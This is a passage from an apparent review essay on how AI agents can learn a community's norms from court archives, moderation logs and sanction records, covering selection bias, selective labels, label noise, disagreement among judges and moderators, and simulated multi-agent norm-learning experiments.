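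Unlike a dataset, a fitted model also gives an answer for any description an engineer supplies. But its answer for this manufacturer is based on firms that kept plenty of stock, so it will probably forecast that a two-day delay is acceptable. Testing the model on held-out cases won't reveal the mistake if the engineer picks them at random from the same archive, because they will mostly resemble the training cases. The agent most needs a forecast when a case is unlike earlier ones, since it could look up the answer to a familiar case.

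Ukraine's courts provide a severe test of how well models predict judgments when circumstances change. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) used 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from before the war, from 2014 to 2021, and from the full-scale invasion that began in 2022. The models had to predict whether a court granted a claim fully, partly or not at all. One model trained on pre-war cases scored 68.2 on later pre-war cases but 41.0 on wartime ones. Guessing among three equally common outcomes would score about 33. Ovcharov breaks down the results by outcome for a smaller model, whose predictions worsened most for dismissals, probably because martial law had created new grounds for dismissing a claim.

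Scores fell mainly when models trained on older decisions were tested on newer ones. General-purpose models trained on wartime decisions did well on pre-war ones, perhaps because recent judgments still cite the older law. Retraining the pre-war models on each later period in sequence raised their wartime scores by 16.5 to 19 points without lowering their scores on the older cases.

These were small models by current standards, and a larger one might handle an unfamiliar statute better. But large language models also have trouble with changes in the law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested them on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the introduction of a new Civil Code. The models had to determine which version governed each case, which usually depends on when the events happened. They were right in over 70 per cent of cases governed by the new law and in fewer than 25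 per cent of those governed by the old. They had a good deal of information about both versions and the rules for choosing between them, but they tended to apply the newer one.

Archives also contain decisions that courts have since overruled. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that even the best models identified overruled precedents with only about 80 per cent accuracy, and that accuracy was lower for older cases.

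None of these court studies tests how well a current large model, using only documents available beforehand, forecasts decisions made after its training ended, which is what a retailer would most want to know. Moderation research has come closer to testing one part of the problem, performance in unfamiliar communities. *MoMoE* (2025) evaluated a moderation system on 30 subreddits that had not supplied its training data. But the subreddits had to come from an existing archive of removed comments, because scoring the system required known answers. A new community with no archive is harder to test, and an agent entering one has less information on which to base its predictions.

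### Learning at the moment of action

Most of these criticisms apply to a model that an engineer trains once and then leaves alone, which is not what the 2026 proposals recommend. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes that agents assess the community's norms when they are about to act, and says that this capacity "cannot be pre-loaded in the agent". Hadfield accepts that past decisions help an agent build a model of an institution, but argues that an agent trained on them must keep watching what people do. Hadfield's example is mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic, when expectations changed so quickly that old observations soon misled people.

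The evidence partly supports this reply. In the Chinese study, hints about which law applies at a given time substantially improved the models' answers, so information given when a model makes a decision can correct a habit from training. Ovcharov's retraining results also show that recent decisions help, although somebody has to make those decisions before a model can learn from them.

However, an engineer who accepts the reply loses some of the definition's appeal. An archive is no longer enough, and a score on held-out cases shows only how well an agent predicted last year's labels. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) suggests using a series of dated test results to predict how models will perform later, and studies how the choice of model changes as the results age. That could help where norms drift gradually, but it would have been little use after a sudden change, such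 as the one a Ukrainian court-prediction service faced when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022.

Li and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues invent the community and write its hidden norm themselves, so they know the right answer and can score agents clearly. Such tests can expose failures that would not show up in an archive, such as copying other agents' harmless quirks along with the norms they enforce. But the retailer's suppliers may disagree about how long it can decently delay a payment, and they may not punish delays consistently. Nobody has yet shown that an agent that does well in an invented community would do well among those suppliers.

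## Where the labels come from: courts, moderators and sanction records

When a retailer pays a small supplier three weeks late, the delay rarely becomes a labelled example in a dataset. Someone first has to notice the problem, which is easy with a missing payment but harder with a quiet switch to inferior goods. The supplier then has to report it, but may keep quiet if it depends on the retailer's orders. A lawyer or trade association has to decide the complaint is worth pursuing. The retailer has to contest it, because if it pays there is nothing left to decide. The two sides must fail to settle before a decision, and someone has to publish that decision where an engineer can find it.

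If half of the late payments that reached each of these six steps got past it, fewer than 2 in 100 would reach the archive. The archive's small size matters less than its bias, since each step keeps some kinds of cases more than others. People are more likely to notice conspicuous wrongs, and victims are more likely to report them if they can risk making enemies. The cases pursued tend to involve large sums and good paperwork. When both sides can foresee the outcome, they often settle or leave the case uncontested, and published records omit whatever the parties or the institution keep private.

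### What moderators miss

Researchers can rarely count violations that nobody acted on. Reddit is an exception, since a comment that breaks the rules stays online until someone removes it. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) looked for violations of eight norms that most large subreddits enforce, such as those against personal attacks and pornographic links. They trained classifiers on comments removed from 97 subreddits and applied them to a large sample of comments. Human annotators checked some of the comments that the classifiers flagged and some that they didn't.

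Moderators removed 4.86 per cent of the violating comments in 2016–17 and 10.54 per cent in December 2020. The rate depended heavily on the kind of violation. In the earlier period, moderators removed about 35 per cent of comments with pornographic links and 4 per cent of misogynistic or vulgar ones. Park and colleagues suggest that software can spot a pornographic link more easily, and that Reddit may put more pressure on communities that leave such links up.

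A model trained on these removals, with all other comments as its examples of acceptable ones, would learn that vulgar abuse is mostly fine. Some communities do tolerate it, but Park and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that tolerance explains why moderators leave 19 violations in 20 online. Violations remained common after they excluded political and sexually explicit subreddits, where tolerance is most likely, and subreddits with more moderators per comment had fewer violations left online. The second finding suggests that moderators miss many comments they would have removed.

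The record is narrower still because not every community publishes its moderation logs. *The Gray Area* uses logs from 24 subreddits that chose to make them public, and most of those subreddits deal with politics or other controversial subjects. Of the 3.7 million comments in the logs, about 594,000 came with a reason that the researchers could interpret. From the rest, a model could learn what the moderators did but not which rule they thought they were applying.

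### Which disputes reach judgment

Settlement is the filter that legal scholars have studied most closely. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that disputes that reach trial are not a representative sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model behind this argument and review its later history.

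Suppose that courts award damages when a late payment, after allowance for every excuse, amounts to more than 30 days' delay. Both sides know this rule. They are unsure how many days the excuses are worth, and each makes an estimate with a typical error of five days. They go to trial if

P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J,

where P_p is the supplier's estimate of its own chance of winning and P_d is the retailer's estimate of the same thing. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S their combined cost of settling, and J the damages at stake. If a trial over 1,000 dollars costs 200 dollars more than a settlement, the supplier has to be at least 20 percentage points more optimistic than the retailer for a trial to happen. Otherwise some settlement leaves both better off, and the model assumes that they find it.

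If the supplier estimates the delay at 30 days, it gives itself a 50 per cent chance of winning. A retailer that estimates 25 days gives the supplier a 16 per cent chance. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If the estimates are instead 20 and 15 days, they are still five days apart, but both sides expect the supplier to lose. They put its chances at about 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so they settle.

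Trials therefore cluster around the legal standard. When the parties forecast outcomes very accurately, they settle all but the closest cases. Those cases fall about equally on either side of the standard, so plaintiffs win about half. If the courts tightened the rule from 30 days to 20, suppliers would have stronger claims overall, but the parties would settle most of those too. The remaining trials would cluster around 20 days, and suppliers would again win about half, so an observer couldn't tell from the win rate alone which rule the courts were applying.

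Priest and Klein restricted their prediction that plaintiffs win 50 per cent of trials to disputes in which both sides have the same amount at stake. A doctor accused of malpractice may have more at stake than the patient, because losing could also damage the doctor's reputation. In that case, the model predicts that patients will win fewer than half of the trials.

Klerman and Lee accept that selection is real, but they reject Priest and Klein's conclusion that win rates carry no information about the law. That conclusion holds only if nearly every dispute settles. Priest and Klein believed that nearly all did, because only about 1 per cent of American cases reached trial, but judges dispose of many of the others by motion. A better estimate of the American settlement rate is about two-thirds, and in many other countries it is 20 per cent or lower. At those rates, many of the cases left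 for courts to decide are not close, so a change in the legal standard will usually change the win rate. Klerman and Lee had also shown in 2014 that inferences about the law from win rates remain possible in later models, where one side knows more than the other about the strength of the case.

Lee and Klerman (2016) finally proved that, under Priest and Klein's assumptions, the win rate approaches one half as the parties' forecasts become perfect. At that limit, however, no disputes would go to trial, so there would be no win rate to measure.

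The direct evidence for selection is good but not uniform. In a study of malpractice claims that Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test, experts read the files of settled and tried claims and judged whether a medical error had occurred. About 10 per cent of the claims involving an error went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of the others. With equal numbers of each kind, errors would make up half of the claims but only 30 per cent of the trials. But Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found that settlements and judgments in New York were very similar in size. They concluded that selection there might be small or absent, but also showed that models with selection could produce the same figures.

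Whether the absence of settled cases harms an AI agent's predictions depends on what the archive records. A model that reads the facts of each case is better placed than a scholar who counts wins, because close cases show the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. But the missing cases can mislead the model if the parties settled because of facts the archive omits. If hospitals settle whenever their internal notes reveal a mistake, the patients' claims that reach trial will be weaker than settled claims that look similar, and a model trained on trials will underestimate how often such treatment counts as negligent.

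### Labels that exist only for chosen cases

Computer scientists faced a similar difficulty when they studied whether algorithms could improve on judges' bail decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if a judge releases that defendant. The labels therefore cover only the defendants judges chose to release, partly based on information that no dataset contains. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long known this problem as verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors order the definitive test for only some patients. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from policing, hiring, tax auditing and content moderation.

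Missing labels are more complicated for norms than for bail. When a defendant stays in jail, the missing label is whether they would have appeared in court if released, which has a definite answer. When nobody complains about a late payment, the missing label is a decision the trade association never made, so an engineer has to guess what it would have decided if someone had complained.

Unequal detection can distort such a record badly. Suppose small and large retailers each make 1,000 payments, and 200 in each group are late enough to count as violations. Suppliers of small retailers complain openly, so 40 per cent of those retailers' violations are recorded. Suppliers of large retailers are afraid of losing the business, so only 10 per cent of the large retailers' violations are recorded. The record contains 80 violations by small retailers and 20 by large ones, a fourfold difference between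 groups that commit violations at the same rate.

An agent trained on this record would estimate the chance of a violation at 8 per cent for small retailers and 2 per cent for large ones. Testing it on other entries from the same record wouldn't expose the mistake. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups comes from biased labels or from real behaviour. To find out, someone would have to audit a random sample of invoices from both groups and submit every late one to the association.

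The two figures are still correct as forecasts of punishment. If every recorded violation leads to a sanction, large retailers face a quarter of the risk. But the agent would be wrong to conclude that the association regards late payment by large firms as acceptable. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents to forecast the label and the sanction separately, but an engineer who has only a record of sanctions cannot distinguish the two.

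### What statistical remedies can recover

An analyst who knows the detection rates can correct the counts. Each recorded violation by a small retailer stands for 1/0.4 = 2.5 violations, and each by a large retailer for 1/0.1 = 10, which restores both totals to 200. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use a more elaborate version of this weighting and state two conditions for it. Among cases with the same recorded facts, whether a case has a label must be unrelated to what the label would be. Every kind of case must also have some chance of receiving a label. If suppliers of the very largest retailer never complain, weighting cannot recover its violations because none are recorded.

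The analyst also needs a source for the detection rates. An analyst who guessed 20 per cent for large retailers would conclude that they commit half as many violations as small ones. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers methods for data in which some positive cases are labelled and the rest of the data is unlabelled. It describes a form of the problem in which the chance of a label depends on the case. For example, a sick person's decision to see a doctor depends on money and on how bad the symptoms are. Sanction records have this form. A boycott shows that somebody objected, but people who don't boycott could approve of the conduct, not know about it or be afraid to object.

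Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges release many more defendants than others. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, because their outcomes are known. The researchers remove the defendants an algorithm rates riskiest until the share released matches a stricter judge's, then compare how often the remaining defendants and those the stricter judge released failed to appear. This works if the judges see similar defendants. For late payments, the equivalent of a lenient judge would be an association that heard nearly every complaint.

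*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses an example from small loans to show how much uncertainty remains without such help. If an algorithm refuses someone to whom a loan officer lent money, the repayment record shows which decision was right, but there is no such record if the algorithm accepts someone the officer refused. Suppose people whom only the algorithm would accept make up 10 per cent of applicants, and both kinds of mistake count equally. These people might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the difference between the algorithm's error rate and the officers' could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide.

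D'Amour is commenting on a proposal by Ben-Michael and colleagues for a randomised trial in which AI assists the human decision-makers in some cases and not in others. Random assignment makes the two sets of cases alike on average, so the missing outcomes cancel when the researchers compare decisions made with and without assistance. For an algorithm acting alone, the trial narrows the range but does not reduce it to a single number. A range can still be enough for a decision. Liu and colleagues show that an analyst can sometimes replace an existing algorithm with one that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels would have been.

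*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* takes another approach, supplying some of the missing labels where experts always agree. It argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-makers saw. If no association has ever taken up a complaint about a one-day delay, for example, an engineer might reasonably label such delays acceptable. But in an order that protects only an elite, people consistently ignore peasants' complaints, and this method would label the conduct the peasants complained about as acceptable too.

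All of these remedies treat conduct as fixed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the harder case in which people change their conduct in response to the model that decides which labels anyone will see.

### Describing a dog and judging its owner

A complete set of labels can still mislead if the people who supplied them were answering the wrong question. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), which Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, tested a common shortcut. Because asking people whether something breaks a rule is awkward and expensive, engineers may instead ask them whether certain facts are present and let a computer apply the rule.

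The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and a policy for online comments. Each prohibited three features. The dog code, for instance, barred dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 online workers labelled each item under each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, workers said which features they saw, without reading the code, and the researchers counted any reported feature as a violation. In the normative condition, workers read the code, said whether the item broke it and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

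People found more violations when they were only describing, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, workers were less likely to report the feature when they were judging a violation. The two conditions produced significantly different labels for 3.5 per cent of the comments and 37.8 per cent of the meals, including 63 per cent of the meals on which describers often disagreed.

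Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the gap. It remained even when describers were told what the labels were about, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. It also made no difference whether workers gave their verdict before or after their reasons, or whether the question asked about violation or compliance. The paper suggests that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong finding of violation may harm a person, while a wrong description harms nobody. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

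The team then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's judgments of violation. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate, and they wrongly classified more items as violations in all four settings. Accuracy fell by about as much as it would from adding 20 to 40 per cent label noise or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the training data. For the comments, switching a small language model from descriptive to normative labels improved its accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while using a larger model with descriptive labels improved it by 2.1 per cent.

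The workers applied invented rules to strangers' photographs, and a building manager with a real tenant might judge more harshly or more leniently. The models are also old, but the bias is in the labels, so a more capable model would reproduce it more faithfully. The remedy is to ask people the same question the institution answers. Hadfield, in *Can AI be better trained?*, accepts that this means paying for carefully designed labels, probably separately for each application. Court archives already consist of judgments about violations, so the finding matters most for labels that engineers commission and for systems that detect facts and then apply a rule.

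### When judges and moderators disagree

American immigration courts provide some of the clearest evidence that officials can answer the same question under the same law very differently, although an asylum decision grants or refuses protection and does not label anyone's conduct as punishable. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), a report from a nonprofit data research project, covers six years of decisions. In the San Francisco court, one judge granted 97.1 per cent of applications and another granted 4.8 per cent. In New York, the highest and lowest rates were 92.4 and 2.6 per cent.

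If two judges with grant rates p and q heard the same cases, they would agree in at least |p + q − 1| and at most 1 − |p − q| of them. The two San Francisco judges would therefore agree in at most 7.7 per cent. But real caseloads differ, and TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) notes that grant rates also reflect the applicants' nationality, whether they have lawyers and whether the government is detaining them. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) found that two scores, one for partisanship and one for variability among individual judges, captured about 58.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

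Equal grant rates don't prove agreement either, since two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on every case or on none. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) uses the recorded features of cases to calculate the minimum rate at which immigration judges must agree. For a group of 20 judges in New York, the minimum ranges from about 33 per cent to more than 50 per cent across judges. Agreement this low is unlikely, according to the study, because it would require a judge to weigh the unrecorded facts differently from colleagues. Agreement is higher if judges weigh those facts similarly, but nobody can confirm this from the records because each application normally goes to one judge.

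Moderators leave better evidence because several of them sometimes act on the same comment. In about one in seven cases in *The Gray Area*, two or more moderators took contradictory actions. Some of these conflicts were plainly corrections. For example, one bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". When a bot acted first and a human acted last, the bot had usually removed the comment and the human approved it. Humans also reversed one another, and the moderator who reversed a decision had on average 51 days more experience than the one who made it.

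Disputes were more common when the decision depended on what a user meant. Trolling accounted for almost 10 per cent of the disputed cases for which moderators gave reasons and about 5 per cent of the undisputed ones. Formatting violations rarely led to disputes. The language models in the study also did worse on cases that humans disputed than on those they didn't.

### What random errors do to a score

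When violations are rare, even a modest error rate can make most "violation" labels wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 acts are violations and that an institution mislabels each act at random with a probability of 15 per cent. On average, it correctly labels 42.5 violations and wrongly labels 142.5 acceptable acts as violations. Only about 23 per cent of the resulting 185 "violation" labels are right.

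A model that classified every act correctly would match these labels 85 per cent of the time, while one that called everything acceptable would match them 81.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy alone would therefore show a difference of only 3.5 points between a model that had fully learned the community's norms and one that had learned none of them.

These errors are nevertheless the easiest to correct. A true violation still gets the right label 85 per cent of the time, so with enough examples of each kind of act, a model can learn which kinds are violations. Anyone who knows the error rate ρ can calculate the true share of violations from the observed share m as (m − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ), which here is (0.185 − 0.15)/0.7, or 5 per cent. The formula is sensitive to mistakes about ρ. An engineer who believed the error rate was 10 per cent would estimate the share of violations at 10.6 per cent, more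 than twice the true share.

Collecting several labels for each act also helps. If five people labelled each act independently, each with the same error rate, the majority would be wrong in 2.7 per cent of cases, and about two-thirds of the "violation" labels would be right. But courts rarely decide the same case that many times. A majority also removes only mistakes that people make independently, which is why averaging the judgments of 20 describers for each picture did not remove the harshness that Balagopalan and colleagues found.

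### Final and infallible

These calculations assume that there is a correct label, which the institution sometimes fails to assign. If the institution's decision settles what is punishable, it is not obvious that the decision can be wrong. Hart addressed this puzzle in *The Concept of Law* by comparing a court to the official scorer in a game. Players who know the scoring rule can keep score themselves, but they appoint a scorer to settle their disputes. The scorer's ruling is final even when it is wrong, and it can be wrong because the scoring rule remains in force and the scorer's job is to apply it.

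Hart contrasted this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. That scorer could never make a mistake, and the players could only guess the next ruling. Hart thought a game could survive some bad calls, but if they became frequent and the players kept accepting them, the players would be playing scorer's discretion instead.

The narrow version of normative competence comes close to treating every institution's labels as correct by definition. If the target is the label that the court applies, even a mistaken ruling is correct. This is sensible for the retailer that loses the case, since suppliers who follow the court will shun it whether or not the judge misread the contract. It is misleading for other retailers, because the court will probably not repeat a ruling that lawyers recognise as a blunder. An agent should therefore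 treat such a ruling as settling that dispute, but as weak evidence of how the court will decide the next one.

*The Gray Area* treats the last moderator action on each comment as the correct label, because that decision lasted. This is reasonable for predicting which comments stay up. But the last moderator to review a comment may have been careless, and experienced moderators who reverse newer ones presumably think they are correcting a mistake about the rules.

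The asylum figures raise a different problem, because two judges who would stand by opposite answers after long reflection aren't making random errors. Under Hadfield and Weingast's common logic, each act has one label that everybody can work out, but the judges on the San Francisco court seem to apply different rules. However much an agent knew about that court, it could forecast only the odds of each label. The formal definition, in which every act is either permissible or not, could accommodate this by making the judge part of the situation. But the label would then depend on something other than conduct, and people usually have to act before they know who will judge them.

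Changes over time also need separate treatment. In June 2026, according to TRAC, immigration judges granted 5.5 per cent of asylum applications, compared with over 50 per cent earlier in the Biden administration. The government had replaced many of the judges, but among 130 who served throughout, three-quarters denied a larger share of applications in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. Averaging the old and new decisions, as if the change were noise, would produce a forecast that fitted neither period.

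Correction methods can adjust for missing cases and random errors under assumptions that need to be justified, but they cannot determine which rulings are errors. Suppose an archive contains hundreds of two-day delays labelled acceptable, and then a court rules for the first time that such a delay wronged a manufacturer with almost no stock. Software that searches for mislabelled examples would probably flag this ruling because it contradicts all the similar-looking cases. If the engineer deletes it, the model loses its only example of a rule that other manufacturers may already be relying on.

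## How agents learn the classification and act on it

An agent in a community can watch what people there punish, so it need not depend on an archive. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers built several small simulated worlds to study how agents might learn a community's labels this way and how those labels might change their behaviour. Most of the agents were small neural networks, trained from scratch, that gathered berries or apples on a grid. The results are early demonstrations, far from producing an agent that could buy goods for a retailer. But because the worlds are so simple, it is easy to tell which behaviour the agents learned and which the designers supplied.

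### Learning from everyone's punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) put sixteen agents in a field of red, green and blue berries. Berries of each colour grow faster as that colour fills more of the field, so the group eats best if everyone plants the same one. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries and half from green, so they disagree about which colour to plant, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour they last planted and tend to turn grey after eating, which lets others see who has been planting.

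An agent can "zap" another at short range. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for a while. The game's rules don't make any colour right or wrong, so an act counts as a transgression only if the group has tended to zap similar acts.

Whenever one agent has another in range, a public record stores the scene and whether the first agent zapped the second. Each agent trains a classifier on this record, much as the engineer in the earlier example trained a model on a trade association's decisions. A zap counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval, even if the agent didn't zap because it was busy eating. The agent gets a bonus for zapping anyone its classifier labels "disapproved" and a penalty, usually twice as large, for zapping anyone else. It gets no bonus for behaving well and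 has to learn to do so from being zapped.

Each training batch contained 32 zaps and 1,024 occasions without one, but the two groups had equal total weight. An ideal classifier trained this way gives a probability above one half to any scene that draws zaps more often than average. Suppose agents zap on 3 per cent of occasions overall and on 5 per cent when the target is grey. The classifier will label grey agents "disapproved", and the bonus will then encourage everyone to zap them. This helps to explain how a weak habit that began by chance can grow into a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. The equal weighting also means that the classifier's output does not estimate how likely punishment is, and an agent would need that estimate to do well by the formal definition of competence.

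Over 20 runs, the leading colour came to make up more than half of the berries on average. The groups earned more than groups of ordinary learners, even after losses from zaps. The number of zaps hardly changed, so the improvement came from how agents used them. But results varied widely between runs, and some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. In those groups, an agent that predicted disapproval perfectly would have helped keep everyone worse off.

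Vinitsky and colleagues also tested a second game, in which agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record. Most real communities are closer to the case without a public record. When agents kept training their classifiers throughout, the group's earnings rose early and then fell, possibly because once punishment has eliminated an act, the record gains no new examples of it and the network stops classifying it as forbidden. In the main experiments, the researchers avoided this problem by freezing the classifiers after 50 million steps, but a frozen classifier can't adapt if the community later changes what it forbids.

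### An institution on the map

*Altared Environments* uses almost the same field but adds an institution, an altar like the one in the apple-picking experiment. Here the altar is a patch in the middle of the map that displays the approved colour, red. An agent that steps onto it keeps a copy of the display in a memory slot. Punishment is scored as in the apple-picking experiment, so an agent makes a net gain of 10 points by zapping anyone who isn't red, and the target loses 10. At the start of training, the agents don't know that the display is related to the scoring.

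The paper compares this world with one that has the same rewards and penalties but no altar, and with another where zapping brings neither reward nor penalty. Agents in the last world never agreed on a colour. In both of the others, over 95 per cent of the berries ended up red. The agents with an altar earned the most reward, not counting what agents gained or lost by punishing. They also punished correctly more and more often as training went on. Agents without an altar largely stopped punishing, and several of them planted other colours or nothing.

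However, the altar displayed red throughout, so an agent could have learned from the payments alone to zap anyone who wasn't red. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that agents learned to consult the altar. A test would have to change the display and check whether the agents' punishments changed with it. The paper predicts that agents who can read an altar will adapt quickly to a new one, but it leaves the test to future work.

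### Finding out which institution people follow

A newcomer to a real market may find a court, a trade association and a local official all issuing labels. Sarkar and colleagues analyse the choice among them using correlated equilibrium, a concept from the game theorist Robert Aumann. In such an equilibrium, each player acts on a shared signal, and nobody can gain by ignoring it while the others follow it. At a traffic light, for example, a driver with a green light does best to go because drivers on the other road have a red light and will stop.

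For punishment, an institution's labels serve as the signal. Let C* be the institution's classification and C′ any other classification that agent i might use, including its own private judgment. If w_i is what agent i gets from punishing and being punished, the condition is

E[w_i(C*_i, C*_others)] > E[w_i(C′_i, C*_others)].

The boycott game illustrates why this might hold. A buyer who boycotts alone gives up a profit of 4 and deters nobody, so boycotting makes sense only when the other buyer will do it too. Buyers can meet this condition by all following the court or by all following the trade association. A newcomer can't tell from the labels which one they follow, so it has to watch what people do.

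Sarkar and colleagues built a "normative module" around the language model GPT-4. The model proposes actions, and the module checks whether the community and each institution would criticise them. It gives every institution a weight, which it updates with the Weighted Majority Algorithm, a standard method for deciding which of several advisers to trust. If each mismatch with the community halves an institution's weight, three mismatches leave it with an eighth of the weight of an institution that has always matched. The agent then chooses an action, treating criticism based on the trusted institution's labels as a penalty.

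The test took place in Normative Orchards, a simulated village with up to five crops. Chieftains announce which crop to harvest. The other villagers follow fixed scripts and criticise anyone who acts differently. In one experiment, the only chieftain called for apples, but the villagers ignored the call and criticised those who obeyed it. With a single villager present, the newcomer with the module still picked apples, especially when it had many crops to choose from. With five villagers, it almost stopped picking them, while a newcomer without the module went on picking a high proportion of apples. The other experiment had several chieftains, and all the villagers followed one who called for apples. The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90 per cent of the time in every version, while the one without it often failed to settle on them.

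Each result comes from only three trials. A more serious limitation is that all the villagers picked the same crop in both experiments, so a newcomer that simply copied its neighbours would have scored perfectly without learning whom the village followed. If a chieftain announced a new crop that nobody had picked yet, an agent that knew whom the village followed could switch at once, while a copier would have to wait for its neighbours to switch. A retailer's agent faces the same situation when a court rules on a new kind of delay before any supplier has reacted.

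### Inferring rules from what people give up

An agent may also be able to learn a community's rules without seeing anyone punished. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) starts from the observation that people who follow a rule often pass up something they want. If several hungry agents walk past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, a rule against taking them is a good explanation. *Full-Stack Alignment* later proposed the same kind of inference for AI systems that work among people.

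The learner considers 68 possible rules, some prohibitions and some obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it is more than 30 per cent dirty. For each rule v, it calculates the value Q_v(s, a) that each act a would have in situation s to someone who pursued their own interests but obeyed the rule. The learner assumes that others choose more valuable acts more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q_v(s, a)), and uses Bayes' theorem to update its belief in each rule.

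Suppose the learner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rule against taking a neighbour's apples is in force. It expects an agent to walk past the apples 90 per cent of the time under the rule and 20 per cent of the time without it. Each agent that walks past multiplies the odds that the rule is in force by 4.5, and after four of them the learner is about 96 per cent confident that it is.

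In the experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods needed millions of steps to learn from punishment. By the end, it had recognised 83 per cent of the real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it inferred were real, or roughly four real rules and nine spurious ones. Some of the spurious rules overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidence. For example, the cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move about while it was very dirty and inferred that doing so was forbidden.

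The learner made the opposite mistake about farmers, who had a duty to pay the cleaners. A farmer had to run after a cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner's confidence that the duty existed stayed at about 40 per cent. A buying agent in a market where firms struggle to pay on time could similarly wrongly conclude that nobody minds late payment. Punishment would help it distinguish a rule that people find hard to keep from one that doesn't exist.

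Obligations were also harder to pass on. When inexperienced agents replaced old ones, a prohibition on overharvesting survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, but the group eventually forgot all of its original obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps. Only a few agents had each duty, so newcomers had fewer chances to see anyone perform it.

### Why a group might want silly rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also had three learners start with no established rules. The learners tried out possible rules, took each other's behaviour as evidence and came to agree on some rules. Many of these were silly rules, which are enforced or accepted rules whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. They probably arose here as a by-product of the agents' dislike of breaking any rule they believed in, though other researchers have argued that silly rules can be useful.

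Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. In one season, they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips but used only nine of the arrows, because they killed most of their game with a shotgun. These practices matter a great deal to the Awá, who mock the one man who uses bright feathers. An AI system that copied only the useful steps would break the community's rules even if its arrows worked well.

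The paper explains such rules by the information they provide. In its model, people belong to a group because other members punish those who break important rules, but nobody knows exactly how many members are punishers. Each round pairs a possible victim with a bystander and draws a rule at random. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but still finds out whether the bystander is a punisher. Leaving aside the loss from taking part, membership is worthwhile when more than half of the members are punishers.

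Suppose 60 per cent of bystanders punish violations, and a long-standing member estimates this share correctly. If the estimate carries the weight of 50 observations, meeting one bystander who doesn't punish lowers it only to 59 per cent. If a shock reduces that weight to two observations, the same encounter lowers the estimate to 40 per cent, and leaving the group starts to look sensible. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, the member can observe ten bystanders for each interaction in which anything is at stake, and so has a better chance of correcting the mistake before leaving.

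Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. When members' confidence was shaken without any change in the group to justify it, about 75 per cent of the groups in which nine in ten interactions were silly still existed after 250 timesteps, with an average of 50 members. Surviving groups with fewer silly rules lasted only after losing most of their members. When the share of punishers actually fell to 40 per cent, the groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which is an advantage in the model because membership now left members worse off.

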